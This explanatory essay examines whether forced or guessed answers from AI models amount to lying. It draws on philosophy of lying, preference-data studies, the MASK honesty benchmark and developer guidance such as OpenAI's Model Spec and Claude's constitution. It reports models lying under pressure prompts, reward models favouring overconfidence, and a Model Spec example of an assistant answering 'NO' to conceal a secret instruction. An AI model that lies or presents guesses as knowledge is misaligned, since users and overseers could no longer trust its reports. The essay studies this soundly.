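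Comparisons used in training suggest that raters dislike hedging, but not that they prefer emphatic certainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined public preference datasets and found that raters chose replies with phrases such as "I think" 9% less often than plain statements. But they chose plain statements slightly more often than emphatically certain ones. The comparison can't rule out that the hedged replies were worse in other ways.

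A reward model trained on these datasets penalised hedges far more heavily. It gave plain openings such as "The answer is" an average score of 4.03 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the formula above, a gap that large would mean raters almost always prefer the plain version. The test used openings without answers, which may have exaggerated the penalty. But *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached high or low confidence scores to the same reply and found that every reward model it tested tended to favour high confidence.

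In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared false answers with refusals. They showed 599 people true and false answers to general-knowledge questions. Most participants also saw a few replies that said "I'm unable to answer that question." On a five-point satisfaction scale, true answers scored about 0.75 points above false ones, and answers of either kind averaged about 1.9 points above refusals. People were therefore much more satisfied with a false answer than with none, although they rated false answers as less accurate than true ones.

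If raters in training judge replies the same way, they will teach models to guess. But participants rated one reply at a time and lost nothing by believing a false answer. The questions also had known answers, so a refusal was a real failure. Giving a reason for an occasional refusal raised satisfaction with it from 1.23 to 1.91.

A tie option wouldn't correct this bias, because someone who prefers a doubtful answer to none is reporting that preference accurately. Nahar and colleagues recommend assessing correctness separately from users' satisfaction, since the two can move in opposite directions. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which first-person hedges in a model's answers made users' own answers more accurate, but made users less confident in the model's answers and less willing to act on them.

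## Whether a forced answer is a dishonest one

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison argued for warning the public that ChatGPT "will lie to them". He reported in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them* that quite a few readers objected to the word "lying", because a machine can't lie deliberately. The same dispute arises over any answer that someone gives because no other reply was allowed. To settle it, we need to define lying and establish who knows that the answer is a guess.

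### Lies and their neighbours

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as telling another person something one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. The statement need not actually be false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, thinking that he is somewhere else. The comrade turns out to be in the cemetery, but by this definition the prisoner still lied. Someone who sincerely repeats a falsehood does not lie.

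Philosophers dispute both parts of this definition. According to *Lying and Deception*, several have recently argued that a lie needs no intention to deceive. The Encyclopedia also quotes a looser wording from 1973, which requires only that the speaker does not believe the statement. The difference matters for guesses, because someone who picks a date at random for a stranger's birthday doesn't believe it is right, but it is less clear that she believes it is wrong. She should think it 99.7% likely to be wrong, yet people with one ticket in a 365-ticket raffle usually say that they will probably lose, not that they will lose.

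A speaker can also deceive without lying. In one of the Encyclopedia's examples, a man asks his girlfriend whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week. She truthfully replies that the ex has been ill for two weeks, but she had a date with him the night before. Ellin's definition of deception, quoted in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, covers misleading truths like this one, as well as deliberately withholding information so that someone draws a false conclusion. A speaker who hides that an answer is a guess may be deceiving in the second way.

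A bluff is a pretence of having something one lacks, such as a good hand of cards or a good memory. Poker players accept bluffs as part of the game, while a student who pads an essay with an invented historian hopes the examiner won't notice. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described another category, bullshit, which is talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. The bullshitter cares only about the effect, whereas a liar has to keep track of the truth to steer people away from it.

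### Four answers

A candidate who guesses blindly on a four-option history question is 75% likely to be wrong and may well believe the answer is false, but the guess isn't a lie. The examiner has the answer key, and the candidate is not trying to change the examiner's mind about history. Examiners also expect guesses, and some marking schemes correct for them, so a lucky guess need not mislead them about what the candidate knows. Inventing a source in an essay is different. In Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a student who credits Thomas Edison with the cotton gin and cites a made-up book by a historian named John Smith. This student is bluffing by claiming research that never happened.

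Most people who gave opinions on fictitious bills seem to have inferred what the bill did from its name, so they had no reason to think their answers false. Those who answered to avoid looking ignorant were pretending to have heard of the bill. The interviewers in the British study came closer to lying than either group, because they presented an invented bill as real and needed people to believe them.

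The third answer is the birthday that DeepSeek-V3 made up for Adam Kalai. The prompt had told the model to answer only if it knew, so giving any date amounted to claiming that it knew. A person who gave three different dates under that instruction would have misled the questioner and, on the looser definition, lied. Applying either definition to a model requires deciding whether it had a belief and an intention. Frankfurt's category seems to fit better because it requires neither. A date is a likely continuation of a question about a birthday, whether or not the date is correct. But indifference to truth poorly describes a model like GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer most of the SimpleQA questions it would have got wrong.

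Finally, suppose the user had said "give your best guess" and the model had replied "15 June". The date would be just as likely to be wrong, but the user would know it was a guess. The model would deceive the user only if it added something, such as an invented source.

### Who knows that it is a guess

The date is the same in the last two cases, so the difference must lie in the context. Philosophers including Roderick Chisholm, Thomas Feehan, Charles Fried and David Simpson hold that asserting something includes vouching for it, or inviting others to trust it. On this view, a respondent who has to guess vouches for the answer unless everyone involved knows that it is a forced guess.

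*a criteron for deception*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a way to quantify this. Under its criterion, a speaker deceives a listener if the speaker expects the statement to make the listener more surprised by the truth, as the speaker understands it. Surprise is −ln p, where p is the probability the listener had given to the truth, so it is greater when the truth seemed less likely.

Suppose neither the user nor the model knows anything about the birthday, so both give every date a probability of 1/365. The user's expected surprise on learning the right date is ln 365, or about 5.9. The model replies "15 June" without qualification, and the user now gives that date a probability of 90% and spreads the other 10% evenly over the remaining 364. By the model's own probabilities, the user's expected surprise has risen to about 8.2, so the reply is deceptive if the model could foresee its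 effect. If the user had asked for a guess and knew that the model had nothing to go on, the reply would not change the user's probabilities, and the expected surprise would stay at 5.9.

The criterion compares an answer only with saying nothing, so it permits some exaggeration. If a user knows nothing about a four-option question and, as before, gives any flat answer a probability of 90%, the answer leaves the user better informed on average as long as the model was more than about 61% sure of it and thought the other options equally likely. A model that is 70% sure but sounds certain therefore meets the criterion, even though it has overstated its confidence.

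ChatGPT displays a general reminder to check important facts, but the reminder doesn't tell users which answers are guesses. The user in the birthday example already allowed for a 10% chance of error and was still badly misled. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger on AI, discusses a proposed rule that would let a model say false things when the user reasonably expects that it is not reliably telling the truth. He worries about how the rule treats fiction, but a general reminder could also satisfy the rule's condition for every answer.

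### Answers quoted without the question

People often read forced answers without knowing that they were forced. Suppose a company has a model fill in the founders' dates of birth for 1,000 firms and forbids blanks. The model has learned 700 of the dates and guesses the other 300. The employee who wrote the instruction knows that some entries must be guesses. A colleague who opens the spreadsheet a month later sees 1,000 dates that all look alike and ends up with about 300 false beliefs, even though no one lied.

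Reports of opinions can lose their context in the same way. Someone who reads that 70% of Americans had a view on the Metallic Metals Act, or that GPT-4o would trade ten American lives for one Japanese life, will probably assume that the respondents could have declined to take a side, but neither format offered a neutral reply. If anyone was dishonest, it was a person who knew this and deliberately left it out.

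The model's responsibility depends on what it was able to say. If software blocks every word outside the permitted answers, the model can't add a caveat, and only the designer can prevent the false impression. A model that writes freely can put the caveat in the answer itself. In an example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, a user insists that the assistant pick a side in a debate. In the approved reply, the assistant says it is flipping an imaginary coin and that it landed on "YES". Anyone who quotes the whole sentence also passes on the caveat. In the spreadsheet, a second column marking each date as known or guessed would likewise keep the caveat with the answer.

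### How MASK separates lies from errors

Testing a model's honesty requires knowing what the model believes, because a false statement alone could be a mistake. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built a test of 1,500 examples around the traditional definition of lying. Each example pairs a fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, with a "pressure prompt" that gives the model a reason to misstate it, perhaps in a press statement for an employer. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the test's six kinds of situation, including inventing statistics, continuing a draft that already contains falsehoods, and sticking to an earlier false claim.

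Separately, Ren and colleagues asked the model about the same fact three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no facts, they added two indirect questions. If the answers agreed, the researchers treated them as the model's belief. They measured accuracy by comparing that belief with the truth, and honesty by comparing it with what the model said under pressure.

Of ten leading models at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 26.6% of cases, and Grok 2 most often, in 63%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate but less honest (rank correlations of 0.87 and −0.60, respectively). These models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but the results show that accuracy can rise while honesty falls.

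Ren and colleagues wrote scenarios in which a false statement could plausibly deceive a real audience, rather than measuring intention. They left out obvious role-play and requests such as saying that the Moon is made of cheese. As a check, they asked GPT-4o afterwards, outside its assigned role, whether what it had said was true, and its answers matched their labels in 83.6% of cases. That is good evidence that the model could tell which of its statements were false, but it doesn't show that it meant to mislead anyone.

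When a model's neutral answers conflict or show a lack of knowledge, MASK records "no belief" and does not count a lie. That follows from the definition, but it affects the score, which is the share of all examples without a lie. A model that lies in 30 of 100 examples, tells the truth in 30, and evades the question or has no belief in the other 40 would score 70%, even though it lied half the time when it had a belief and took a position.

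DeepSeek's three birthdays would also count as "no belief". A model that answered 15 June every time would have a belief by this measure, and would be honest but inaccurate. MASK therefore can't classify an invented birthday as a lie unless the model gives a different date when it isn't under pressure to say something false. It tests for lying well, but is poor at detecting whether a model presents guesses as knowledge.

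### What developers ask of their models

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* covers both problems. It tells the assistant not to mislead users, either by making intentionally untrue statements or by withholding information that would materially change their understanding. It also makes an exception that matches the argument from context. In an example where a user asks for made-up government statistics for a satirical article, a note reads, "It's not lying if the user doesn't have a reasonable expectation of truth".

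A separate section on uncertainty tells the assistant to express doubt whenever it would, or should, affect what the user does. It ranks outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. In one example, a user asks for the MD5 hash of the word "gremlin", a string of 32 characters that the model can't be expected to remember. The approved reply expresses uncertainty and recommends a tool that can calculate the hash. Giving a wrong hash after "I believe it's" breaks the rules, and giving it without those words is worse.

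The ranking doesn't settle whether a model should offer a hedged guess, because the model doesn't know beforehand whether the guess will be right. The decision depends on the guess's chance of being right and on how much worse a hedged error is than silence, which the ranking doesn't specify. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company revised the document in August 2026 to clarify how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The guidance on premises is relevant to questions like those about fictitious bills, where the respondent's main mistake is to accept that the bill exists.

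Anthropic's rules appear in *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), which the company uses in training. One rule, as quoted in *Model Integrity and Character*, is that Claude "only sincerely asserts things it believes to be true". Claude should also express calibrated uncertainty and volunteer information the user would want. The word "sincerely" leaves room for a guess the user has requested, since the model isn't vouching for it. Stating a guessed birthday as fact, when the user hasn't asked for a guess, would break the calibration rule even if the model had no belief about the date for the truthfulness rule to cover. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, quotes Anthropic's reason for such strict standards, that people need to be able to trust what AIs tell them as the systems become more capable and influential.

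Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls OpenAI's document "a north star" and says the company keeps working to bring its systems closer to it. Tests that score only accuracy work against this goal by rewarding guesses, unless they state a penalty for wrong answers.

### Guess, overstatement or deception

Alexander originally meant to call the essay "Lies, Not Hallucinations", but friends talked him out of it. He reasons that a model's false answer is its real best guess, like a student's, because it has no better answer to give. He adds that training rewards correct guesses and doesn't punish wrong ones. That is true when a reward counts only correct answers, but not of pretraining. As one reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out, pretraining does penalize misplaced confidence, because a model's loss is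 higher the less probability it gave to the token that actually came next.

The comparison with a student explains where false answers come from, but it doesn't excuse how a model presents them, because a user, unlike an examiner, is asking for an answer they don't already have.

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) define a hallucination as an error stated confidently, and argue that a wrong answer with a suitable hedge is only a hypothesis. They want models to show "faithful uncertainty", which means that the doubt a model expresses matches its internal doubt. They define internal doubt by how likely the model is to contradict itself if asked again.

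They think this goal is more realistic than eliminating errors, because models can't separate their right answers from their wrong ones well enough. A common measure of this ability is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence scores would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. Published results on factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. In a simulation at 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant withholding 52% of the correct answers. At 0.85, it still meant withholding about 28%. Labelling doubtful answers instead of withholding them would keep the correct ones available.

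Faithful uncertainty and MASK catch different failures. The table applies their definitions to a question about a birthday.

| What the model does | MASK | Faithful uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| States a different date each time, without a hedge | No belief, so no lie | Fails |
| States a different date each time, as a guess | No belief, so no lie | Passes |
| States the same wrong date every time, without a hedge | Honest but inaccurate | Passes, as an "honest mistake" |
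| States the right date in neutral settings and the same wrong one whenever it is under pressure | Lie | Passes, if judged only on repeats of the pressured question |

A model that lies consistently can therefore look faithful, because repeating the question measures how stable an answer is, not whether the model believes it. Yona and colleagues acknowledge another risk, that models will learn to hedge whenever a question mentions something rare, rather than when they are internally uncertain. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports that training for this faithfulness produced more varied and natural hedges than an earlier method did. But its examples count expressed and internal confidence as a good match when both are above 0.5, so a model that was 55% sure and claimed 95% would pass.

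The case for calling false answers deception rests mainly on what happens inside models. Alexander writes that researchers who observe a model while it hallucinates find that features related to deception are active, and he concludes that the model knows what it is doing. Readers of Astral Codex Ten replied that an internal difference is not the same as knowledge. They cited two brain-imaging studies in which people's brains responded differently to true and false memories even when the people did not distinguish between them. Researchers who study memory disorders call such sincere inventions "confabulation", which two of them have defined as "honest lying".

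Kumaran and colleagues' experiment on Gemma 3 27B showed that an internal confidence signal helps determine whether the model answers. If a model states a birthday flatly when this signal is low, it has failed to pass on doubt that was available to it, which would support the charge of overstatement. To support a charge of deception, researchers would have to show that the model gives the false answer because someone will believe it. They could tell the model that the user is about to check the date against a birth certificate. If the model then said it didn't know more often while its internal confidence stayed the same, deception would become a more plausible explanation. They could also suppress the features linked to deception and see whether the model stopped inventing dates.

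However, Joglekar and others (2025) trained models to confess to their own misconduct, and the models learned to admit deliberate violations but not hallucinations. Yona and colleagues, who cite this work, infer that a model can't report errors that it doesn't represent internally. On present evidence, most invented facts are best described as guesses that the model states too confidently.

### Does requiring an answer cause deception?

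Requiring an answer causes inaccurate answers, as it did when Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini never to abstain. The extra errors did not deceive the researchers, because they had banned abstention themselves.

Overconfidence depends more on who reads the result. If a model must reply with a single letter, an answer it is 51% sure of looks the same as one it is 99% sure of. This misleads only readers who don't know about the restriction, or who know about it but can't tell the two answers apart and trust both. It would be more worrying if training on forced answers made a model sound surer in ordinary conversation, where it doesn't have to answer. The direct evidence for this is modest so far and comes mainly from Damani and colleagues.

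Forced formats have the weakest link to knowingly false answers. The models that lied on MASK were free to evade the question, and sometimes did. They lied because the prompt gave them a goal that telling the truth would have obstructed. A forced format can lead a model to give an answer it knows is false only when something also rules out the true answer.

In an example from the October 2025 *Model Spec*, a strictly confidential instruction forbids the assistant to use the word "delve". A user who suspects this quotes part of the instruction and asks whether the assistant has seen that text recently, adding "Answer YES or NO." OpenAI approves the answer "NO" but labels it a lie of commission. "YES" would reveal the secret, and so would a refusal, because the assistant would not have refused if the user had guessed wrong. The yes-or-no format rules out vaguer replies, but the assistant lies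 because OpenAI ranks revealing confidential information as worse than lying.

Sometimes the answer options alone force a respondent to say something false. In the ANES survey, someone who had guessed Mauga's office by luck had to claim either to have looked it up or to have known it already. This is probably not a lie on the traditional definition, because the respondent did not intend to mislead anyone, but philosophers who don't require that intent might call it one. Either way, the researchers received a false report from someone willing to tell the truth, and a third option, "I guessed", would have prevented it.
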